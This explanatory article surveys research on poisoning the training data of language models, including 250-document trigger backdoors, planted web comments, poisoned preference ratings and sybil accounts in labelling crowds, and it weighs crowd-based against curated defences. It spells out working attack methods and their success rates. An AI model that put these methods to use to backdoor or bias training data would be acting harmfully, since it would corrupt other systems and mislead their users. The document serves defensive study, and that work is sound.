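# Crowd-generated and curated datasets as defences against malicious training data

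## How malicious data gets into a training set

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can add examples to its training set has some influence over what the model does. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data in order to corrupt the model. In an injection attack, which is one form of data poisoning, the attacker adds malicious examples to a training set to change the behaviour of any model trained on it. The two broad defences are to have a large crowd produce the data, so that no single contributor has much influence, and to let a few trusted people decide what goes in. How well either works depends on where the malicious examples come from and how many of them an attacker needs.

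Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from data in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. Developers also use preference data, which records which of two model answers a person chose, to train the model towards the preferred kind.

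### From a planted comment to a changed model

An injection attack takes four steps. First, the attacker places poisoned examples, which can be texts, images, labels or ratings, where a collector will pick them up. Second, the collector gathers them along with everything else. Third, training on each example shifts the model's internal numbers slightly towards reproducing it. Fourth, the model shows the behaviour it learned from these examples when it is used. This behaviour may be general, such as a bias towards one brand, or it may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd string of characters, so the model seems ordinary to a tester who does not know the trigger.

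Most planted text never reaches training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much is lost when the text is planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as raw material, and counted those with comments. They replaced real comments with short planted question-and-answer pairs in their own copies of such pages, then ran the copies through the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, an openly documented pretraining dataset. Each percentage below is a share of the pages that passed the previous step.

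| Step | Pages that pass |
| --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocklists) | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the final dataset has to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting software. The filters removed most pages, with or without planted comments. Pages with their natural comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The team didn't post anything on a live site, so protections against bots that leave no mark in a stored page could lower the 0.13% estimate, and another developer's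 filters would also change it. The team also found that planted advertisements fail, because Common Crawl stores a page before its advertisements load.

### Where attackers get in

Comment sections are one opening among several.

- Open web pages: anyone can publish a page of their own, and on many sites anyone can add text to someone else's.
- Contributors: developers buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker can sign up as one.
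- Labellers: people who tag images or choose between two answers can give false judgements without writing a word.
- Dataset maintainers: whoever assembles and hosts a dataset can alter it from within.
- Download links: some datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address on the day of download decides what arrives.

An attacker's limits depend on how they get data into the training set. A person with a blog can write as many poisoned pages as they like, but those pages will make up a tiny share of a web-scale corpus. A labeller may handle a sizeable share of a small preference dataset, but if the developer asks several people about each item, the labeller gives only one of the answers, unless they run several accounts. A maintainer has inside access and almost no limits. The danger from an outsider therefore depends largely on whether a small number of examples, or a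 small share of the data, is enough for an attack to work.

### 250 documents

Earlier research on pretraining mostly assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data. On that assumption, large models look safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more of it. For a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size), 0.1% of the training data would be about 260 million tokens (words and word fragments).

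Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked across Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

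Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model could learn from these documents that gibberish follows the trigger. To test this, the team appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when each successive token is improbable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

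With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. One hundred documents did not reliably backdoor any model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. The UK AI Security Institute pointed out in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that almost anyone can create such content.

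The number of poisoned examples also determined how well the attack worked in the team's smaller experiments. In one, they continued pretraining an open 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Runs reached similar success after the same number of poisoned examples, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

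The number 250 may not apply to every kind of sabotage. The backdoors in the pretraining runs were only a nuisance, making the models produce nonsense or German. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work that it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety guardrails. The fine-tuning runs did get past guardrails, but the attacker's examples were in the final stage of training, so no later training could weaken their effect. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that a commercial chatbot goes through. Anthropic also argued that attackers struggle less with the number of examples than with getting any of their text into the dataset, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

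### When the share matters instead

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a different attack in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed one model to admire a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday prompts as briefly as possible. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable fondness for it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still began to name the target as their favourite when asked for one.

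The team tested whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters more by fine-tuning Gemma 3, an open model from Google, with Catholicism as the target. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share stayed at 40%. A follow-up post by the same team, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), reports that poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, the most potent kind the team had, had no effect when mixed half-and-half with clean examples. Without clean data, 5,000 such answers had pushed mentions of Catholicism above 50%. This is good evidence that clean data dilutes the attack. It also makes the match between the two 40% mixtures slightly less convincing, because two weak attacks may look alike.

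A reader who commented under the post suggested an explanation that would fit both studies, though it remains untested. A simplified model of training shows the idea. Suppose that training brings the model's answers into line with the mixture of answers in its data. For an ordinary prompt *x*, the model then ends up with

P(answer | *x*) = *s* · P_poison(answer | *x*) + (1 − *s*) · P_clean(answer | *x*),

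where *s* is the poisoned share of the examples that resemble *x*. Every clean example of that sort lowers *s*, and the bias shrinks. For a prompt with a rare trigger, the clean data contains no similar examples, so *s* stays at 1 however large the rest of the dataset grows. The attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to pick up the pattern in the first place, and that is a matter of count. Real models generalise between prompts in ways the formula ignores, so it is a sketch and not a prediction.

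Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. They then measured how often a model gave the higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised that figure from 52.5% to 71.5%, and poison at 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. What matters is probably the poison's share of texts that compare the two companies, which is higher than its share of the whole corpus because a general web corpus contains few such texts. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the bias. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of the 19 points it had gained at the higher dose, and the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 of 18.6.

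Whether adding clean data helps depends on the kind of attack. If a developer adds nine million clean documents to a dataset of one million that includes 250 poisoned ones, the poisoned share falls tenfold. That should weaken an attempt to shift the model's opinions, provided the new documents cover the same subjects. But the dataset still contains 250 poisoned documents, so a backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues built would work as before. If the new documents come from the open web, the developer has also given the attacker more places to plant poisoned ones.

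Clean data may help more when a model trains on it after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues kept training the language-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Nolan (2025), in a *Fortune* newsletter on the study, quoted the same preliminary finding and the advice that "Defenders should stop assuming the data set size is enough to protect them".

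### Attempts outside the laboratory

Poison Fountain, a protest project that appeared around the turn of 2026, openly aims to spoil the data that AI companies collect. In January 2026, the news site Futurism reported that the project's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species. Futurism also reported that, according to a source of the technology site *The Register*, the project's members work for major American AI companies. Website owners who take part configure their servers to forward requests from AI crawlers to Poison Fountain's feed, which returns a newly generated page of code or prose for each request. The pages read normally but contain errors.

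Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of these pages and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 68% of the sample, such as a made-up baseball team in a match report or a program that did the reverse of what it should. About a third of the supposedly poisoned pages in the sample were therefore harmless. They also ran the code through the filters that prepared the training data for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-hosting site GitHub.

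Much less of it seems to have reached an archive. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the feed, all from the project's own address. Zhang and colleagues checked one independent deployment and found no trace of it. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers fetch, so they could have collected much more. No one has yet shown an effect on a trained model, and there is reason to doubt a large one. The errors differ from page to page and depend on no trigger, so correct code and facts elsewhere in the corpus should counteract them. Pages made for crawlers can still reach training data, however. Zhang and colleagues found one in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. It came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text.

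The usual example of a state-aligned attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Researchers who track disinformation suspect that the sites are meant for crawlers more than readers, because they publish a great deal and attract few visitors. The network's effect on training is even harder to establish than the motive behind it. Chatbots have repeated its claims, but a chatbot that searches the web while it answers can pick up a claim from a live page, so a false answer alone does not show that anyone poisoned the training data.

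### Whom the developer has to trust

Many contributors write, label or rate the items in a crowd-generated dataset, and none of them controls it. The developer has to trust most of the crowd. The usual safeguard is aggregation, which combines several people's judgements of one item into a single label. If five people label a photograph and the majority decides, four honest labellers outvote one saboteur, and the developer doesn't need to identify the saboteur.

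In a curated dataset, a small trusted group has chosen or checked the sources or items. These curators can admit, reject or change items, so the developer has to trust them to be honest and to notice bad data. The developer does not have to trust the contributors, most of whom could be hostile as long as the curators catch the bad data they send.

Having many contributors does little by itself to protect a dataset. Millions of people write the public web, but each document enters the training set as its author wrote it, without a vote by anyone else. Honest documents can therefore only dilute malicious ones, which does not help if the attacker needs a fixed number of malicious documents, however large the dataset is. A crowd gives real protection when several people judge the same item, which is natural for labels and preference data but expensive for running text.

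Curation directly reduces how many of the attacker's 250 documents reach the training set. But no team can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so developers leave most of the curation to automatic filters. The filters that Zhang and colleagues tested judge a document's form without checking whether its content is true.

Whom an attacker targets depends on how the dataset is built. If a crowd generates it, the attacker tries to become the majority by recruiting accomplices or opening many accounts under different names. If curators select the data, the attacker can write something malicious that looks harmless, change a page after they have approved it, or win over one of the curators.

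## How a crowd limits what one contributor can do

A crowd's protection depends on how many of an item's judges are hostile and how the developer combines their answers. It is much weaker when each item has only one judge.

### When several people judge the same item

Suppose that five people label each item, that the question has two possible answers, and that the majority decides. An honest labeller makes a mistake on 10% of items, a hostile labeller always gives the wrong answer, and the developer picks the five at random from a large crowd. If *h* is the hostile share of the crowd, the chance that any one label is wrong is

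*p* = *h* + (1 − *h*) · 0.10.

The majority is wrong if three, four or all five labels are wrong. The binomial formula gives the probability of that:

P(wrong majority) = 10 · *p*³ · (1 − *p*)² + 5 · *p*⁴ · (1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three labellers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. With no hostile labellers, *p* is 0.10 and the three terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, so the majority errs on about 0.9% of items. If 10% of the crowd is hostile, *p* rises to 0.19 and the majority errs on 5.1% of items. The table gives results for larger hostile shares and for nine labellers.

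| Hostile share of the crowd | One label is wrong | Majority of five is wrong | Majority of nine is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 28% | 13.8% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 37% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| 40% | 46% | 42.5% | 40.2% |

When one labeller in ten is hostile, a vote among five is still more accurate than a single honest labeller, and increasing the number of labels to nine cuts the vote's errors by about two thirds. When 40% of labellers are hostile, the four extra labels barely improve accuracy. Above 44%, each label is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding labellers makes the result less accurate.

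The formula assumes that honest labellers make mistakes independently, but some photographs are blurred and some questions are ambiguous, so honest mistakes are concentrated on the same items. An attacker gains most from these items. When two of the five labellers are hostile, one honest mistake is enough to give them a majority. Three honest labellers make at least one mistake between them 27% of the time on items of average difficulty, and more often on harder ones.

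If five people label each item and the majority decides, three hostile labellers working on the same item control its label, however large the crowd is. The risk therefore depends on who chooses the items. In a crowd of 1,000 people with ten hostile members, labellers who pick their own work can coordinate, so the ten can control the label of any item they choose. If the developer assigns the work at random, three or more of the ten will be assigned to the same item for only about seven items in a million.

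### Weighting labellers by their record

A majority vote counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how reliable each labeller is without knowing any of the right answers, and researchers still use it. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video snippets labelled for states such as boredom and frustration, applied the method as a loop:

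1. Guess the right label for each item from everyone's answers.
2. Work out how often each labeller departs from those guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the labellers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or the loop has run a set number of times.

The full method does not reduce a labeller to one error rate. It estimates a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often that person gives each possible answer when a particular answer is correct. As *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) explains, the matrix reveals where a worker's expertise lies. Someone may recognise cats reliably and still confuse wolves with dogs. For an item with answers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the probability of each possible true label *k* is then

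P(true label is *k*) ∝ π(*k*) · *C*₁(*k*, *a*₁) · *C*₂(*k*, *a*₂) · …,

where π(*k*) is how common label *k* is in the dataset and *C*ⱼ(*k*, *a*) is the chance that labeller *j* answers *a* when the truth is *k*.

For example, suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common. A labeller who is right 95% of the time answers "yes", and two who are right 60% of the time answer "no". A majority vote would give "no", but the formula gives 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for "yes" and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for "no", so "yes" has a probability of 89%.

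The method works well when a labeller always lies. On yes/no questions, that labeller's matrix shows that the answers are reversed, and the formula in effect reverses them back. The method fails if liars dominate, because the recorded answers fit equally well whether most people told the truth or most gave the opposite answer. The starting guess determines which explanation the loop reaches, and a developer can anchor that guess with some trusted labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used two language models as its labellers, started the loop from 400 human annotations and assumed that labellers are right more often than wrong. Even with honest labellers, weighting does not always help. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved that the Dawid-Skene estimator's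 error rate is exponentially small, but found pitfalls as well as advantages when comparing the estimator with majority voting.

Hidden test questions are a more direct check. The developer mixes in items whose answers are already known, without telling the labellers which ones they are, and removes anyone who gets too many wrong. This quickly exposes people who click at random or lie constantly, but it is much weaker against someone who lies about only one subject. If that subject comes up in 2% of items and the developer draws 20 test questions from the same mix, there is a 67% chance that none of them covers it. Even if one does, a single wrong answer would not stand out, because an honest labeller with a 10% error rate would get two of the 20 wrong on average. A developer who knows which subjects an attacker is likely to target can write more test questions about them.

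### Hostile workers who blend in

Reliability weights give an attacker a reason to answer honestly most of the time, because a good record makes an occasional false answer count for more. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied how much damage hostile workers can do if they plan around the weights. The study covered tasks where workers give a number instead of choosing a category, such as rating how strongly a text expresses an emotion on a scale from −100 to 100.

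One of the two weighting methods they attacked, called CRH, alternates between two calculations. The estimate for an item is the weighted average of its ratings. Each worker's weight is

*w* = log(total squared distance of all workers' ratings from the estimates ÷ squared distance of this worker's ratings from the estimates).

A worker responsible for 10% of the total distance gets a weight of 2.3, and one responsible for 1% gets 4.6, so the second worker's ratings count twice as much. The other method, GTM, reaches a similar result by estimating a variance for each worker.

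The researchers added hostile workers to existing data and used an optimisation procedure to choose their ratings. The procedure repeatedly calculated the estimates and worker weights that the hostile ratings would produce, then adjusted those ratings to push the estimates for chosen target items further from their original values. Hostile ratings always stayed between the lowest and highest honest rating for the same item, so a check for outliers would find nothing. When the hostile workers had little chance of changing a target's estimate, the procedure had them rate that item much as everyone else did. This raised their weights, which gave them more influence over the other targets.

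The emotion dataset had 38 honest workers, 700 texts and ten ratings per text. With 10% hostile workers, the attack shifted the estimates for 60 target texts by an average squared distance of 93.69, which corresponds to about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. By the researchers' formula, 10% means adding four hostile workers to the 38, and one hostile rating to the ten honest ones on a typical target. At 20%, CRH gave hostile workers higher weights than honest ones, and GTM also estimated them to be more reliable, so the weighting helped the attacker. Hostile workers who rated at random raised the error only slightly.

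In these experiments the attacker knew the weighting method and every honest rating. Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who could see only some of the honest ratings on the target items, and the damage grew with the share they could see. A developer can therefore make the attack harder by keeping ratings private until collection ends, although the researchers mention that an attacker could still see them by bribing other workers or stealing their passwords.

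They also tested two defences. The first sorts an item's ratings from low to high, splits them into four or five groups, takes the weighted average of each group, and uses the median of these averages. Hostile ratings at the top of the range fall mostly into the top group, so they have little effect on the median. The second defence calculates how much the estimates would change without each worker, and removes the most influential workers before estimating anything. Both reduced the error, and removing workers reduced it more. But the comparison favours the second defence, because it requires the developer to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are hostile. A developer who overestimates that number will remove honest workers too.

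Neither defence is reliable when many workers are hostile. On a dataset of weather forecasts with 30% hostile workers, the median method still had a squared error of 14.57, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees. The attack in that test was designed against CRH, so one designed against the median might do more damage.

### The price of agreement

A developer can also keep only the items on which the labellers agree. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program trained on a children's comic strip could recognise socially acceptable behaviour in other stories. Five workers in the United States judged each event in the test stories, which came from *Plotto*, an old handbook of plots for writers, and from fan-written summaries of science-fiction shows and films. The team dropped a *Plotto* event if more than one worker dissented, which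 cut the set from 900 events to 555. They dropped a science-fiction event if any worker dissented, which cut that set from 800 events to 445.

The team had paid for five judgements on every event and discarded about two fifths of the events, even though there was no attack. The two sets may have lost events for different reasons. If every question had a right answer and workers made mistakes 10% of the time, the rule against any dissent would remove 41% of items, close to the 44% that the science-fiction set lost. The looser rule would remove only 8%, yet the *Plotto* set lost 38%. Workers would have to make mistakes about 27% of the time to explain that loss, so they probably really disagreed about many of the plot events.

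Requiring unanimity is a strong defence against false labels. In the earlier example with 10% hostile labellers, all five labels are wrong on about 0.02% of items, whereas the majority is wrong on 5.1%. But the rule also lets any labeller exclude an item by disagreeing. The developer would lose 65% of the items instead of 41%, and an attacker who disagrees only on one subject could remove most of the data about it.

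Dropping items that labellers disagree on also removes questions on which careful people differ because their values differ, such as whether a character who lies to protect a friend has behaved acceptably. A model trained on the easy cases that remain gets no guidance on hard ones. Keeping the disputed items and taking the majority's answer underrepresents minority views. If a fifth of the labellers belong to a group that consistently sees a question differently from everyone else, they will make up a majority of five randomly chosen labellers only 5.8% of the time. Reliability weighting makes this worse because it counts their consistent disagreement as error.

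Instead of taking the majority vote, a developer can record the split, so that an item with three votes against two gets a label of 60% rather than 100%. This preserves minority views, including the attacker's. One hostile labeller among five usually has no effect under majority voting, but shifts every label they vote on by 20 percentage points when the developer keeps the split.

Preference data is hard to verify because there is often no correct choice between two chatbot answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, argue that even people who check the data by hand cannot reliably identify poisoned preferences, since a strange choice may simply be an unusual opinion. They attacked reward models, which learn from preference data to score answers and then guide the training of a chatbot. Their attacker could only reverse a limited number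 of choices, not write or edit answers. In an experiment on the safety of language models, reversing 0.3% of the choices was enough for nearly complete success in promoting or demoting the answers the attacker had picked, and defences developed for other kinds of poisoning did not stop the attack.

The attacker in that study chose which comparisons to reverse. A simple strategy, reversing those most similar to the target answers, often worked as well as more elaborate methods. A labeller who receives comparisons at random has far less choice, and if four other people judge the same comparison, they will outvote most single reversals. But the developer has to pay for the extra judgements, and many comparisons in preference data may have only one judgement.

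### When nobody else judges the item

If only one person has judged an item, the other contributors can dilute a false judgement but not outvote it. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how poisoning a small share of preference data affects a model. In one set of tests, they poisoned 3% of an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers. They added a trigger, the sentence "What do you think?", to the user's question and had a language model rewrite the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They trained 22 open models on the data, with one planted term at a time, and measured how much more often each model mentioned that term after the trigger than a model trained on clean data did.

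Averaged over the four names, the increase was 0.67 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b but 81.9 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models resisted the attack better than smaller ones in some model families and worse in others. Without the trigger, the poisoned models mostly behaved like clean ones.

The team also varied the poisoned share between 0.01% and 5% and found that the logarithm of the planted name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For Tesla and the model Llama-3-8b, their equation is

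log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41,

where *f* is how often the model mentions Tesla after the trigger and *r* is the poisoned share. At a share of 3%, this gives a frequency of 4.5%. At 1% it gives 0.25%, and at 0.1% it gives 0.07%, hardly more than the 0.06% expected with no poison. Fu and colleagues concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. For this example, their own equation points the other way, and a rule that limits each contributor to 0.1% of the data would leave a lone attacker with almost no effect. The equation fits some of the other names and models less closely, though, and the researchers changed the share within a dataset of fixed size. The number of poisoned comparisons therefore rose and fell with the share, and the experiment can't show whether adding clean data would have helped.

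A second attack in the same study made models worse instead of planting names. The team took 5% of another preference dataset, Ultrafeedback, added the trigger, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. To make the swap hard to notice, they chose pairs of similar overall quality in which one answer was clearly better in a single respect, such as helpfulness. In Llama-3-8b, the trigger lowered the helpfulness score by 48 points. When the researchers kept only the 10% of the data that an automatic filter rated highest, the drop shrank to 8.4 points. A safety filter on the finished model's answers made almost no difference, probably because unhelpful answers aren't usually unsafe.

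Keeping only the top tenth as a defence discards nine clean comparisons out of ten along with the poison. It may also work less well against planted names, because the filter selects for quality and the answers that mentioned Tesla scored almost as high on average as the originals. *POISONBENCH* has limited implications for ordinary labellers, because the attacker in its tests could add words to the questions and, for the planted names, edit the answers too. A person who only chooses between two finished answers can do neither.

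*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with much less access, an ordinary user of a chatbot whose developer trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The user can't write the chatbot's answers, so they ask it to flip a coin and repeat either a true statement or a false one, then give a thumbs-up whenever it repeats the false one. When the developer trains on these ratings, the chatbot becomes more likely to favour the false statement, even in conversations that don't include the coin-flip request.

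The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. They began with an invented animal called a wag and a training set of 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from the attacker. They gave the model questions with two possible answers and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the false one. This happened 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is Wag?" to the coin prompt. An attacker who could write answers straight into the dataset reached 97%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the developer would not have noticed the attack through a drop in overall quality.

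Clean data gave little protection in an experiment with false financial news, such as a report that the American stock market fell 9% in one day. The team mixed different numbers of poisoned and clean ratings and trained the model 240 times for each mixture.

| Clean ratings | False answers preferred, no poison | False answers preferred, 1,000 poisoned ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% |
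| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

Increasing the clean data fivefold reduced the poisoned share from a third to about 9%, but the attack kept roughly 70% of its effect. The clean ratings probably did so little because they came from unrelated conversations and added no accurate information about the stock market. The model had also already trained on the dataset they came from, so it had little new to learn from them. The study did not include ratings of honest answers to financial questions, which might have been a better test of dilution.

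Hilel and colleagues list other reasons for caution. They used one model and one training method, and commercial developers may already filter out ratings of this kind. The test also measured which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability, which is easier to shift than what it writes freely. An attack that taught the model to produce insecure code needed much more poisoned data. With 40% of 5,000 ratings poisoned, the model preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, compared with at most 3% before.

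A developer can make the attack harder in some simple ways. One user who submits a thousand ratings is conspicuous, and limiting how many ratings from each account enter the training data would force the attacker to open more accounts. The developer could exclude ratings of answers that the user dictated in the prompt, since these are weak evidence of the chatbot's quality. Asking a second person to rate the same answer would also help, but only if that person checks whether the statement is true. A reviewer who checks only whether the chatbot followed its instructions would approve an answer that repeats the false statement, because the user asked for it.

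### Adding review to a crowd

When contributors write texts, a project can collect votes by asking other contributors to review each one. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset for training chatbots that more than 13,500 volunteers built this way. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and volunteers wrote all but 8,576 of them, which were machine-generated. Volunteers also gave 461,292 quality ratings, just under three per message on average.

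The project split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening question, others wrote possible answers, and others continued the conversation from there, so a single opening could branch into dozens of messages. Every stage had some form of review:

- Several volunteers labelled each opening question before anyone could reply to it. If they judged it to be spam or unsuitable, the project dropped it.
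- Volunteers labelled messages as spam, as breaches of the guidelines, or as better or worse in quality. The system automatically removed a message once several people had marked it as spam, and human moderators looked at possible breaches of the guidelines.
- Several volunteers ranked competing answers to the same question, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method.
- Authors earned points when others ranked their answers highly, and could lose points when others marked them as spam.
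- A list called the Trollboard showed moderators which users had collected the most negative labels, reports and downvotes. Moderators could delete one message or everything a user had written.

The Trollboard helps moderators spot people who repeatedly submit bad messages, a pattern that item-by-item review can miss because each message may look like a mistake on its own. It also lets a small team check the most suspicious users first. Reviewing opening questions early is useful too, because a malicious one could shape every message that follows it. However, the project used a lottery to decide which openings to continue, and 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations still consisted of a single question when the team published the data.

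These steps protected well against trolls, but it is less clear how well they would work against a patient attacker. Kilcher and colleagues did not test them with planted poison. The reviewers looked for spam, hate speech, personal information and poor writing. A polite, well-written answer with one false claim could pass all those checks, and so could an odd phrase that serves as a trigger. Peer review can still make an attack harder. If reviewers catch half of the poisoned texts, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset, the number that was enough in the pretraining experiments, has to submit about 500. If they catch 90%, the attacker has to submit 2,500, and moderators may notice the pattern.

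Review also has to finish before anyone trains on the data. OpenAssistant could leave deleted messages out of the dataset it released. Wikipedia's volunteers undo malicious edits, but a copy of the site made before they undo an edit will still contain it.

A large crowd can protect a dataset less than its size suggests. Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of very active users contributed a large share of the dataset, and they could not rule out that some had used automated tools. If one of those users had been hostile, the other 13,000 volunteers would have diluted the malicious data much less than if everyone had contributed equally. The volunteers may also have resembled one another. Nearly all of the 270 who answered a survey were men, and people with similar backgrounds are more likely to overlook the same things. This weakens the assumption behind any vote that voters make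 mistakes independently. The system also counted spam marks by account, so one person with several accounts could have removed an honest message alone.

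## When one attacker poses as many contributors

A vote among labellers protects a dataset only if each vote comes from a different person, but the developer can only count accounts. One person who opens many accounts that look like separate contributors, known as sybil accounts, can vote many times.

Suppose that 900 honest people label images for a project and an attacker adds 100 false accounts. The pool is now 10% hostile, so a majority of five errs on 5.1% of items, as in the earlier table. With 600 false accounts, the pool is 40% hostile and the figure is 42.5%. In general, an attacker who wants a hostile share *h* in a pool with *H* honest labellers needs

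*S* = *H* · *h* ÷ (1 − *h*)

false accounts. That comes to 225 accounts for a share of 20%, and 900 for a half. Each account also has to do as much labelling as an honest one, because an idle account casts no votes. One person could not keep up with 600 accounts by hand, but software could.

### Why a system cannot simply count people

The sybil attack is named after *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a short paper about computer networks. Douceur considered systems that store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single hostile computer can destroy it. The copies are useless if one machine is posing as all the strangers, so he asked how a participant could tell that two others are really different.

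He makes several assumptions that help the defender, namely that every message arrives, cryptography works, and hostile participants have limited computing power. But participants know each other only through messages, and no trusted authority certifies that each of them has a single identity. A participant therefore has to test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them.

A useful test requires something that one participant could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. Douceur proved two limits on such tests. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. And unless everyone takes the test at once, the attacker can pass it under any number of names, one after another.

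Both limits apply to a crowd of labellers. If the slowest honest labeller can answer 20 test questions an hour and the attacker's software can answer 20,000, the attacker can pass as 1,000 labellers in that hour. Most projects also accept new contributors over weeks or months, so an attacker with slower software can keep adding fake labellers.

Vouching has similar problems. If the system accepts anyone vouched for by *q* participants, then *q* hostile participants can vouch for any number of invented ones. An attacker with enough resources to pass as *q* participants can do the same alone. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities if honest participants test newcomers at different times. With 900 honest participants and *q* set to 30, the attacker can approach a different group of 30 under each new name and end up with 30 identities.

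Without an authority, a system would need participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone takes at the same time, and more people vouching for each newcomer than there are hostile participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. The proof does not establish how many resources an attack requires, and a developer who cannot rule out false accounts can still make them harder to create.

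A central authority can stop one attacker from posing as many contributors only if it can ensure that each person gets just one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate these attacks, but points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring this. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and costly. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

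### What 600 accounts cost

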